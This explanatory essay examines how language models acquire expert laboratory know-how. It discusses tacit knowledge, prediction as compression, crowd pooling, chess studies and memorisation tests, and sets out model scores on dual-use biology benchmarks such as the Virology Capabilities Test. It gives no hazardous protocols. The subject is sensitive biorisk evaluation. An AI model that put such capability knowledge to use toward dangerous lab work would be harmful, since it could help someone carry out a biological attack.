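# Where language models get expert know-how, and why the source matters for risk

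## What experts know but rarely write down, and how models are tested on it

Large language models are programs that generate text after training on enormous collections of writing. People now ask them practical questions that used to need an experienced colleague, such as why a cell culture died or why an experiment gave no result. On several tests of laboratory troubleshooting, the leading models outscore specialists in the relevant field. This is puzzling because much of what experienced practitioners know never reaches a textbook, and researchers disagree about how models trained mostly on text learned it. The disagreement matters because advice that helps a student fix an experiment could also help someone carry out a dangerous one, and a safeguard such as removing certain documents before training helps only if the know-how comes from those documents.

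### Knowledge that people have but do not write down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holders do not or cannot fully put into words. As the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) describes its opposite, explicit knowledge, as knowledge that people can express in words, rules or other formal representations. A bread recipe is explicit knowledge, while a baker's sense of when the dough has been kneaded enough is largely tacit. Recipe writers try to capture that sense with phrases like "until smooth and elastic", which mostly help people who already know how the dough should feel.

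A common laboratory problem illustrates the distinctions. A student wants to copy a short stretch of DNA from spinach leaves by PCR, the polymerase chain reaction. She extracts DNA from the leaves and mixes it with an enzyme and with primers, short pieces of DNA that mark the two ends of the stretch. A machine heats and cools the mixture through about thirty cycles, each of which can double the number of copies. She then runs the product through a gel, where a successful copy shows up as a band. Her lane is empty, but the positive control in the next lane shows a bright band. The control used the same enzyme, primers and machine, with DNA that has worked before. A colleague looks at the gel and tells her to dilute her DNA tenfold and repeat the PCR. Leaf extracts often carry substances that block the enzyme, and dilution reduces their effect.

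The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, and this student's lab work involves all of them. The first is know-how that people could state but don't, because nobody asked or because it seemed too minor to publish. The tip about dilution was like this before anyone wrote it down, and "unwritten but sayable knowledge" is a fair name for it. The second is skill of the hands and senses, which people acquire by practice and Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge. An example is drawing the alcohol off a barely visible pellet of DNA without sucking up the pellet. The third is know-how that belongs to a community, which newcomers learn only by working among its members. An example is knowing how faint a band can be before colleagues stop believing in it.

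The word "tacit" also has two meanings, and the dispute about language models depends on the difference between them. Know-how can be tacit for one expert even though some or all of it is written down elsewhere. The student's supervisor may dilute leaf extracts out of habit without knowing why, although the manual of an extraction kit gives the reason. Other know-how is tacit in a stronger sense because nobody has written it down, such as a laboratory's private trick for one difficult plant, passed on in conversation. A model that has read millions of documents could have picked up the supervisor's habit from them, but not the private trick. If it still gave the right advice about the difficult plant, it would have to have got that advice another way, perhaps from examples that experts wrote specially for training or by working the problem out.

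Some know-how falls between these cases, because nobody has stated it but people's writing displays it. Cho and colleagues studied an example using 700 online tutoring conversations in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake in mathematics. Each conversation came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, some of these conversations and prompted it to write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. They then gave the steps to people with no experience of tutoring mathematics. These novices came closer to the experts' standard than novices who received steps that expert teachers had described in earlier interviews. Each of the five groups in the experiment had between 85 and 99 participants. GPT-4o also rated replies, which is a reason for some caution, though Cho and colleagues compared its ratings with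 those of experienced tutors.

So the teachers' typed replies contained some know-how that the teachers could not fully state when asked. This is a real finding about tacit knowledge, but it comes from a trade practiced by writing to pupils. A chat log captures some of a tutor's skill, while a steady hand with a pipette would show up in text only indirectly, if at all, and how much of bench skill can be put into words is disputed.

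### From training text to an answer

A language model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the corpus for the company's model Beam contained 23.8 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training changes the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its output. Learning something about troubleshooting helps the model predict sentences in a troubleshooting guide, so the parameters come to hold factual content that nobody entered item by item.

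Post-training comes later and uses chosen examples, ratings or rewards. In one form, reinforcement learning (RL), the model gets no text to copy. It attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever produced the good attempts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used RL on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields to teach two of its models to reason before answering. The text such a model generates before its final answer is called its thinking, or chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its current flagship, says that through training the models learn to refine this thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. Some training falls between pretraining and post-training. Reflection AI, for example, put Beam through an intermediate phase that included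 scientific and other niche material.

Models answer with an element of chance, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try on a question succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model that is right one time in five has a pass@10 of about 89%. Beam gives a worked case. On a set of ten DNA-design tasks it passed 23 of 28 completed attempts, a pass@1 of 82.1%, yet it solved all ten tasks at least once in three tries, a pass@3 of 100%. A wide gap between the two numbers suggests that the model can reach the answer but does not do so reliably. The measure has a trap, though. Someone who guesses blindly among four options also reaches a pass@10 of about 94%, so a high value means little where guessing is easy.

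Information is encoded if the model's parameters store it, whether or not the model can produce it when asked. Recall is producing an encoded fact in answer to a question. Inference is combining encoded information to reach an answer that is not itself encoded. Because a model can fail to recall a fact it has encoded, it is hard to establish that the fact was not already encoded.

If the student describes the empty lane in her gel to a model and gets the correct advice to dilute the DNA tenfold, the model could have produced that advice in different ways.

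The model may have recalled the advice from a troubleshooting guide in its training data that described this exact pattern, a missing band beside a working control, and gave dilution as the remedy.

The advice may also be pooled from many sources, none of which contains it in full. For example, a forum post might report trouble with spinach, a thesis footnote might mention that leaf samples worked only after dilution, and a kit manual might warn about residues, while several other people wrongly blame the enzyme. Training on all of this could give the model a tendency to offer advice that no single author wrote down, with frequent, consistent remarks outweighing stray ones. If this blending happened before the student typed anything, the combined advice is already encoded in the parameters, and giving it is a kind of recall.

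The third route is deduction. The control succeeded with the same enzyme, primers and machine, so those work. The fault must lie in the student's DNA sample, the only difference between the two tubes. Either the sample holds too little usable DNA or it holds something that blocks the reaction. Diluting the sample tenfold is an easy way to tell which. Dilution cuts a blocking substance to a tenth, while losing nine-tenths of the DNA sets the reaction back only about 3.3 doublings (2 to the power 3.3 is roughly 10) out of thirty or more cycles. If a band appears after dilution, something was blocking the reaction. A model could go through these steps with no stored rule about leaves, provided it had encoded how PCR works and what a control is for.

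The student cannot tell from the advice which of these happened. A written explanation would not settle the question, because it could also have come from a guide.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

To find out whether models have expert know-how, testers need questions that a capable non-expert cannot answer by searching the web. The best-known collection is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, an organisation that works on pandemic prevention. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test aims to measure how well models give the troubleshooting advice that researchers usually get in lab meetings and hallway conversations. The test covers dual-use laboratory methods, which serve beneficial research but could also serve harmful ends. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous.

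Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Contributors needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and averaged just under six. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question under double-blind conditions. Finally, SecureBio tried the questions on non-experts with web access and removed those the non-experts could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

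Each question describes an experimental scenario. In the version that testers normally use, four to ten statements follow, and a candidate gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false one. Scores under this rule look low, and a fairly modest gain in judgement can nearly double them. For example, if every question had six statements and a candidate judged each one independently, someone who was right about 78% of the statements would score about 22% on the test, and someone who was right about 87% would score about 43%. Blind guessing scores almost nothing, since four statements allow sixteen combinations and ten allow 1,024.

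SecureBio set the human baseline by giving virologists questions on the methods they had named as their strongest. They averaged 22.1%, and they had internet access, according to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). In 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions those virologists had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. The Center for AI Safety, whose researchers helped develop the test, reported in its newsletter that all but one of the frontier models had outperformed the experts. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, some months before companies began releasing models trained to reason at length.

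Those figures are now out of date. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and did better than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so. OpenAI reports 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, or 63.11% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. Safety training makes the model decline some questions that it could probably answer, and the adjusted figure is an upper bound on what it can do. Models that anyone can download are close behind. In July 2026 SecureBio revised the test to 279 questions, 107 of which need no image. On those 107, Reflection AI measured 52% for Beam and 56.4% for GLM-5.2, the best of thirteen downloadable models. The experts' score on the text-only part is 21.1%.

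Reports use different versions of the test with different human baselines, so anyone comparing models across reports has to check the version first. In 2025, for example, OpenAI used a set of 350 SecureBio virology questions and reported an average human score of 40%, almost twice the usual baseline. Still, the models score higher than the average expert whichever version is used.

Models also outscore experts outside virology and on questions that aren't multiple choice. SecureBio's 200-question test of routine molecular biology is the closest to the student's PCR. The median expert scores below 33% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%. World Class Bio tests rare expert knowledge with 96 free-form questions, which graders score against a rubric. Biologists with doctorates average below 14%, and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. Comparisons with individual experts are less reliable than comparisons with the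 average, because each expert answers only a subset of the questions. For example, GPT-5.5 beat all but one expert on World Class Bio, and that expert had answered only two questions.

The VCT's answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, so a high score means agreement with a small panel. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and the models may have been right in some of them. More importantly for the question of where models get know-how, the search filter shows only that non-experts failed to find the answers. The answers may still be written down behind a journal's paywall, in an old thesis, in a forum reply, or under a technical term that a non-expert would never type. A model trained on those texts would not have had to search for them.

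The test's format also limits what it can measure. To write a question about a piece of know-how, a virologist has to put it into words, and reviewers have to recognise the wording as correct. The test therefore measures knowledge that can be put into words, even if it may not be written down anywhere else. The images also require some trained perception, but the test doesn't measure manual skill.

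### OpenAI's tacit knowledge test

OpenAI runs a separate test called "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", which it built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, spread across the stages of a biological attack. To answer the tacit knowledge questions, an outsider would have to track down the people who wrote relevant papers or know people in the field. OpenAI says that only people who have tried the protocol themselves know the answers to the troubleshooting questions.

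Few of these questions test tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, since a paper's author can evidently supply the answer when asked. They test knowledge that can be put into words but has not been written down. This knowledge is meant to be more thoroughly unwritten than what the VCT tests, because a fact that one has to get from an author by telephone should not be in the corpus. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the questions fit this description, because OpenAI has never published them. Keeping them private protects against a model having memorised the test, but it does not guarantee that the facts behind the questions have stayed off the web.

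The test has two human baselines. A PhD expert at the 80th percentile scores 63%. The consensus baseline, which OpenAI calculates by taking the answer most experts gave to each question, is 80%. The experts did not confer, so the 17-point gain comes only from combining their answers, which cancels out many individual mistakes. In mid-2025, every model OpenAI compared scored between the two baselines.

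GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, but refusals and evasive answers lowered its score. Counting them as correct raises it to 90%. On 60 questions, these percentages correspond to 38 and 54 answers, a difference of about 16. Without those 16 questions, Astra got 38 of 44 right, or 86%, which is above the expert consensus. This calculation assumes that the questions it declined were about as hard as the rest, and they may not have been. OpenAI suspects that the test is saturated, meaning that scores are too near the ceiling to distinguish one model from the next, and is considering retiring it. Many other biology tests have become saturated too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that two of three prominent tests were largely saturated, the exception being the VCT.

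OpenAI tests its models on two further troubleshooting benchmarks, which are useful to compare because both require short written answers. For TroubleshootingBench, PhD scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves and devised three faulty runs for each. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps. ProtocolQA Open-Ended uses well-known published protocols, each with a gross error inserted and a description of the failed result.

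| Test | Format | Human reference | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions, select all true statements | mean expert 22.1% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 questions, one of four options | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on unpublished protocols, short answer | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |
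| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions on published protocols, short answer | 80th-percentile expert 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |

Astra scores above the human baseline on the unpublished protocols but below it on the published ones. This fits poorly with the idea that models only retrieve stored text, since we would then expect them to do better on the published protocols. It is weak evidence, however, because different people wrote the two sets of questions, different experts supplied the baselines, and a scientist's private protocol may depend on the same general principles as a published one.

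### Three explanations

There are three proposed explanations for the models' performance. The pooling explanation, which SecureBio favours for its own result, is that pretraining gathers what many practitioners wrote in many places, and the model's answers approximate a consensus that no single expert holds. The later-training explanation is that the know-how comes from what developers add after the general corpus, such as selected scientific material, expert-written examples and rewards for solving scientific problems. The reasoning explanation is that the models store mostly general principles and work out specific answers when asked.

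Each of these accounts may partly explain a single answer. In the student's case, the model could have picked up scattered complaints about leaf extracts in pretraining, learned to look at the control first in post-training, and combined the two in a few lines of reasoning to arrive at the advice to dilute.

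## The view that models pool what many experts have written

When an experiment fails, researchers usually ask colleagues for help. A virologist at SecureBio recalls that, as a doctoral student, she or he showed pictures of gels and cells to colleagues who had worked with a technique for anywhere from two to twenty years. SecureBio explains the models' test results similarly. Papers, patents and online forums contain scattered pieces of what specialists tell one another, so training on them gives a model something like the combined advice of hundreds of specialists. If so, know-how that seemed tacit because no single expert could supply it is in the written record, in fragments.

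The evidence for this view comes from scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The test's answer key reflects agreement among a few virologists, and the leading models matched it far more often than individual virologists did. SecureBio concludes that the training text represents the field's consensus well and that the models are showing "the wisdom of the crowd".

SecureBio also argues from timing that training in long reasoning could not have first put the models ahead of the virologists. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat the median virologist, dates from February 2024, and models trained to reason at length arrived only that autumn. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model either, and it did better than about three quarters of the virologists.

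That conclusion holds, but it is narrower than it may look. Gemini 1.5 Pro had gone through post-training like other commercial chat models, so the date doesn't show whether its know-how came from the general corpus or from what its developers added later. A model can also combine facts without special training in reasoning, for instance by writing out a few steps when prompted. And a model had to answer only about one question in five correctly to beat the median virologist. Reasoning models have since raised the best score well above Claude's, but their training text also differs from that of the older models, so the rise is not clear evidence that reasoning was responsible.

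### Prediction as compression

If models pool expert writing, they must do so as a by-product of learning to predict text, because no step in training collects opinions and counts them. The link between prediction and compression explains how this could happen.

The link goes back to Claude Shannon's work on information in 1948. A good predictor can store text in little space, because it needs to record only what it failed to expect. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) gives the exact relation. If a model assigns probability P to a text, the best possible code for that text has length

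bits = −log₂ P(text)

A word the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a word it gave a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to lower the average number of bits per word over the corpus, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out, so learning to predict and learning to compress are the same task. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), researchers turned language models into working compressors that were competitive with standard ones on text and even on images and sound.

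Nobody can unpack the compressed text without the model, so strictly the size of the parameters counts towards the compressed size as well. A model that kept a copy of every document would have compressed nothing. Literature compression, which means storing regularities from a vast body of text in a much smaller set of parameters, therefore requires selecting what to keep.

The student's leaf problem illustrates that choice. Suppose a thousand passages about failed PCR on leaves recommend dilution. A model with no grasp of the subject might give the word "dilute" a probability of 1/64 where the remedy comes up, a loss of six bits each time. Once the model has learned to connect leaf extracts with dilution, the probability might rise to 1/2, a loss of one bit. The connection therefore reduces the loss by five bits in each of the thousand passages. Now suppose one forum poster blames the colour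 of the tube. Learning that can reduce the loss by a few bits only once, and it also uses some of the model's limited parameters. Training changes the parameters in many small steps. The thousand passages all move them in the same direction, while later steps tend to undo the change made by a single post.

This is only a tendency, since models do reproduce some passages word for word. It also creates a problem for SecureBio's account, because compression treats a rare truth like a rare mistake. Storing one laboratory's trick for one difficult plant, posted once, saves no more bits than storing the nonsense about the tube. So the account works well for know-how that many people hold and mention in passing, but badly for know-how that only a few people ever wrote down.

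### How sources that are mostly wrong can add up to a right answer

A consensus can exist even when individual experts rarely match it. Suppose a troubleshooting question has eight possible answers, only one of them right, and each source gives the right answer 30% of the time and each wrong answer 10% of the time. Each source is usually wrong, but among 100 independent sources, the right answer gets about 30 votes and each wrong answer about 10.

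A wrong answer could still come out ahead by chance, but it rarely does. The right answer's lead over any particular wrong one averages 20 votes, with a standard deviation of 6, so a wrong answer can catch up only if the lead falls more than three standard deviations below its average. Even with seven wrong answers, the right answer finishes alone in first place more than 99.5% of the time. This depends on the number of sources, and with only ten it happens just under half the time.

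A model trained on these sources would learn to give the right answer a probability of 30%. If it sampled its answers from the probabilities it had learned, it would do no better than a typical source. To benefit from combining the sources, it has to favour the most probable answer, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it does so. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. The right answer's probability rises from 30% to 56% at a temperature of 1/2 and to 92% at 1/4. Close to zero, the model gives the right answer almost every time.

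This depends on the errors being independent, which they wouldn't be if some of the 100 sources had copied the same wrong answer from an old manual.

| Sources that copied one wrong answer | Average votes for the right answer | Average votes for the copied answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 27 | 19 |
| 17 | 24.9 | 25.3 |
| 40 | 18 | 46 |

Seventeen copies are enough to put the wrong answer ahead, but a wrong answer can also win without any copying. If 30% of sources give the right answer and 35% make the same tempting mistake, consulting more sources only makes the mistake more likely to win. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves this for votes in general. In the extreme case where every voter errs on the same questions, a vote is no more accurate than a single voter.

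Errors can spread easily through laboratory writing, since people learn from the same manuals and supervisors and copy each other's protocols. How often this happens in virology is unknown, but models do make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Some of this agreement probably arises because exam writers design wrong options to be tempting, but we would also expect it if models learned misconceptions from overlapping training text.

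Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) sampled each model three times per item and found that a model's errors were almost perfectly correlated across samples. Taking the majority of three reduced the average loss by only 0.001. This fits the pooling view, because each sample draws on the same experts' writing. But any model with settled answers would behave this way, wherever it got them.

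### Chess models that beat their teachers

The best demonstration that a model can outperform the people it learned from comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) started with about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained small models to predict the written record of a game, character by character. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They did not give the models the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. To rate each model, they had it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

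At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. They surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if all the experts face the same situations and contribute equally, a model that faithfully reproduces the mixture of their answers cannot beat the best of them. At a low temperature, the model can beat the best expert because it favours the most probable answer.

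Most of the improvement came from a few positions. A weak player often plays sensibly until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so a vote removes most of the blunders. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 in some. Troubleshooting may be similar. Most of what a student does at the bench is fine, and she needs someone to catch the one bad step.

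The third model did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, because the moves played in common positions varied less as ratings rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than random mistakes. Stronger players presumably tend to make the same mistakes as each other. If that is also true of scientists, pooling should help less the more the practitioners in a field share the same mistakes.

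Chess also gives a model more examples to pool than virology does. Opening positions recur thousands of times in the data, while a particular failed experiment may come up in a handful of documents or in none. Even in chess, most positions after about move 16 were unique, so the model had to treat similar positions alike. A model pooling laboratory advice would have to do this nearly all the time, recognising that a complaint about spinach and a footnote about oak leaves describe the same problem. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect is limited. Pooling removes errors, but they claim no evidence that it lets a model devise solutions beyond those of human experts.

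Later experiments used experts who differ in what they know. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, so that no model could already have been trained on the facts, and had simulated experts write about it. The simple voting effect was strong. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right and their errors were independent, the trained model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

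They then gave the experts specialities. These experts were often wrong outside their own field, but a model trained on their writing could still come close to perfect accuracy, even when each expert had only 1% of the facts right. This required many experts who wrote mainly about what they knew. That setup probably describes scientific literature better than a vote in which everyone counts equally. The people who write the manual for a plant DNA kit have seen far more leaf extracts than the average forum user, and they write about little else. Misconceptions that are common among outsiders do less damage if outsiders rarely write about the subject.

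Combining facts from different specialities was much harder. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required two facts, where no single expert knew both. The model had learned nearly all the individual facts, yet it answered only 34% of these questions, against 20% for a crude shortcut. Restating the facts in more varied wording raised the figure to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it above 60%. The model had a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to today's systems. But the difference in difficulty matters for SecureBio's account, because its "scattered pieces" could mean many partial statements of the same advice, which pooling handles well, or separate facts that someone must first combine, which looks more like inference.

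### Leaked questions and familiar cues

In a weaker version of the pooling explanation, high scores reflect something less useful than the content of what experts wrote. Test questions may have leaked into the training text together with their answers, or the wording of the options may give the answer away. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation in this narrow sense as reproducing a sequence of words almost exactly, an ability that usually fails when the wording changes by more than a little. A model that passed the VCT this way might not help a student with a new problem, whereas a model that had absorbed the consensus of practitioners would.

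Medicine is the best place to look for the difference, because licensing questions are public and widely copied online. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 such questions. To check for leakage, they showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. Some of these may have been good guesses, since distinctive options hint at the subject, but a rate that high suggests the models had seen some of the questions. However, the models were about as accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct. If their scores had depended mainly on leaked questions, accuracy should have been lower there.

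The answer options mattered much more. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them and had the models write their own answers, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some drop is expected, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one, for people as well as models.

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, reached a similar result with over 38,000 questions. They rewrote about two thirds of them, for example by removing the options or by requiring the exact set of true statements. The best of their 21 models lost 28.4 percentage points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones, although the researchers found little sign of leakage. So a score can be inflated without leaked questions. This is mildly reassuring for the VCT, because its usual format already requires the exact set of true statements.

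A more pointed test alters a question so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option with "None of the other answers" in questions from a standard medical test. A clinician confirmed 68 of the altered questions. All six models scored lower on these than on the originals, by 9 to 38 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%. The two reasoning models fell least, DeepSeek-R1 from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%.

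These drops somewhat overstate the problem because, according to *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), models are generally bad at choosing "none of the above", even when they have the relevant knowledge. A better design changes the facts of the case and keeps the format the same. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) did this with 100 new questions in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. One question describes a patient on blood thinners, a detail that usually points to bleeding in the brain, but the patient was born without a brain. The best models, from 2024 and early 2025, scored between 48% and 52%. Five physicians did clearly better, averaging 66%, though the questions were hard for them too.

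Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the same idea on a much larger scale in *MedEinst*. They wrote 5,383 pairs of cases that differ only in a few symptoms, which change the correct diagnosis. Many models that got the original case right gave the same diagnosis for the altered one. GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptom altogether in more than 35% of its errors. Yet GPT-5 was also one of three models that Chen and colleagues used to check that the altered cases pointed to the new diagnosis. It may well have had the medical knowledge it needed and still favored the more typical diagnosis.

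Models also fall back on familiar answers in tests outside medicine. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a test that changed the rules of problems, such as the order of operations in arithmetic. Two small models' scores dropped from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0%, often because they still applied the usual rule. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), models repeated the stock solutions to classic puzzles after researchers had altered the puzzles to make those solutions wrong. Larger and newer models still have trouble when conditions change. In *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), the best of six frontier models scored 64.62% on 220 open-ended "what if" questions from science and the humanities. There were no unaltered versions of these questions for comparison, so the score shows that such questions are hard, but not that familiar answers caused the errors. Many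 altered-question tests also leave the cause uncertain because, as *MemoReason* (2026) points out, they compare a real set of questions with an invented one that may differ in difficulty.

A model that had pooled the literature would fail in the same way, so these failures don't show that the models only memorised their tests. Bleeding in the brain comes up often in the literature on blood thinners, and a consensus drawn from typical cases will favour the typical answer. Similarly, suppose the positive control in the student's gel is also empty. Diluting the leaf DNA is now the wrong advice, because the control contains no leaf DNA and the fault must lie in something the two tubes share. A model with a strong association between leaves, missing bands and dilution might still recommend dilution. None of these studies tested altered questions about laboratory troubleshooting, so they don't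 show how often this would happen.

The results from the altered questions do count against the idea that models always work out their answers from principles. Stored associations clearly have some influence, and sometimes override the details in the question.

A test on new problems can rule out leakage more directly. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, gave models the problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which the organisers had kept secret. The problems ask contestants to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. Members of the Olympiad's jury graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 received 79.5 points, and 70 was enough for a gold medal. The researchers also removed the names of the languages and the background information, to test whether the models were relying on what they had read about those languages. Opus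 4.8's score fell by 3 points, well within the margin of error.

High scores therefore don't require leaked questions. The result is weaker evidence for SecureBio's own explanation, because an Olympiad problem contains everything needed to solve it, and there is no written consensus on it for a model to absorb.

### Whether the consensus is in the corpus

SecureBio infers from the models' scores that the training text must contain the virologists' consensus, but the scores are the only evidence for this explanation. Nobody outside the laboratories that built the leading models can check the training text. The scores could be the same if the models had learned from expert-written examples added later, or had worked out the answers from general principles.

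The models' scores also look low for a crowd of experts. If every VCT question had six statements, the average virologist's score would correspond to judging about 78% of statements correctly. If nine such virologists voted on each statement and made independent errors, the majority would be right on about 97% of statements and would score about 84% on the test. GPT-6 Astra falls well short of that, even with its refusals counted as correct. The 84% is only a rough guide, because real questions vary in length and some are much harder than others. Still, if the models do contain the wisdom of hundreds of specialists, their scores don't reflect much of it. The specialists may share many of their errors, or the relevant know-how may appear in far fewer documents than SecureBio supposes.

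The cases where models consistently disagreed with the answer key are similarly ambiguous. On the pooling view, the models' answers may reflect the views of more experts than the few virologists who wrote and reviewed a question, and those experts may be right. But the models may equally have absorbed a misconception that is common in print and that the reviewers had learned to avoid through lab work. Someone would have to run the experiments to find out which explanation is right.

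Researchers outside the laboratories often cannot see what a model was trained on. Sánchez and colleagues could not analyse the training data of most of the models they tested, because the developers had not released it, so they estimated prior exposure from how much material about each language is on the web. Nananukul and Kejriwal likewise acknowledge that nobody can measure leakage directly without the training data. Open models partly solve this problem, because researchers can search the training data for the documents behind an answer, or a developer can leave documents out and train the model again.

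The pooling explanation can be tested on models whose training corpus is open. If it is correct, models should do better on laboratory problems that many people have written about than on equally difficult ones that few have. Where most of the written advice is wrong, models should be wrong in the same direction.

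## The view that later training on scientific material supplies the expertise

Even a laboratory's private trick for one difficult plant could reach a model without being published. A developer could pay someone from the laboratory to write a question about the plant, along with the right answer, and then train a model on both. This possibility is the strongest argument for the later-training explanation, because if a model gives correct answers that nobody had previously written down and that it could not work out, someone must have written them for its training.

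Developers do buy material of this kind, and on a large scale.

### What developers buy from scientists

OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer specialist questions, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Each question took about two hours. One required a biologist with a doctorate to summarize and compare the laboratory methods for measuring how variants in regulatory DNA affect gene activity, then recommend one for a project with a budget under $50,000. OpenAI used the answers to help its models handle similar questions from customers. The figures come from one unnamed person who worked on the project.

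Most of such an answer would restate published papers. The recommendation would draw on more than the papers, because choosing a method that a laboratory can afford takes experience, and researchers seldom publish their reasons for such choices. So OpenAI paid about $200 for a literature summary and a small amount of knowledge that experts can put into words but haven't written down.

Specialised companies recruit many of these experts. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a project at one such company, Mercor. Several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for a good answer. The article says AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars for grading criteria, because a computer can test whether code runs but has no such test for most other work. The article's main subject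 was a writer, not a scientist, and her managers never told her whose model she was training.

Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report, puts its network at over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers and its payments at more than $4 million a day. At the company's stated average of $111 an hour, that would buy about 36,000 hours of work a day across all professions. These are Mercor's own numbers. According to the Swedish report, the experts look for problems the current model gets wrong and then correct its answer, so their effort goes to the gaps that earlier training left.

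Job adverts show that the expertise suppliers seek includes laboratory know-how. Handshake, another supplier, advertised for doctoral-level biologists with at least two years in a wet lab and extensive familiarity with protocols. In 2026 OpenTrain AI wanted biologists to design hard problems and write step-by-step solutions. In a Mercor advert reposted by the jobs site aitrainer.work, the work includes writing research-level questions, answers and grading rubrics, and giving feedback on wet-lab protocols. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, says in *Join our evals team!* that expert biologists help it assemble training data as well as tests. The adverts don't show what ended up in any particular model.

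Suppliers also sell whole tasks for RL, each with an automatic grader. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, questioned 18 people in this business and found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. They also cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on the simulated workplaces in which models attempt such tasks. Those questioned expected most growth in coding and office work, and biology comes up only through a partnership between Anthropic and Benchling, a company that makes laboratory software, so this should not be read as spending on science.

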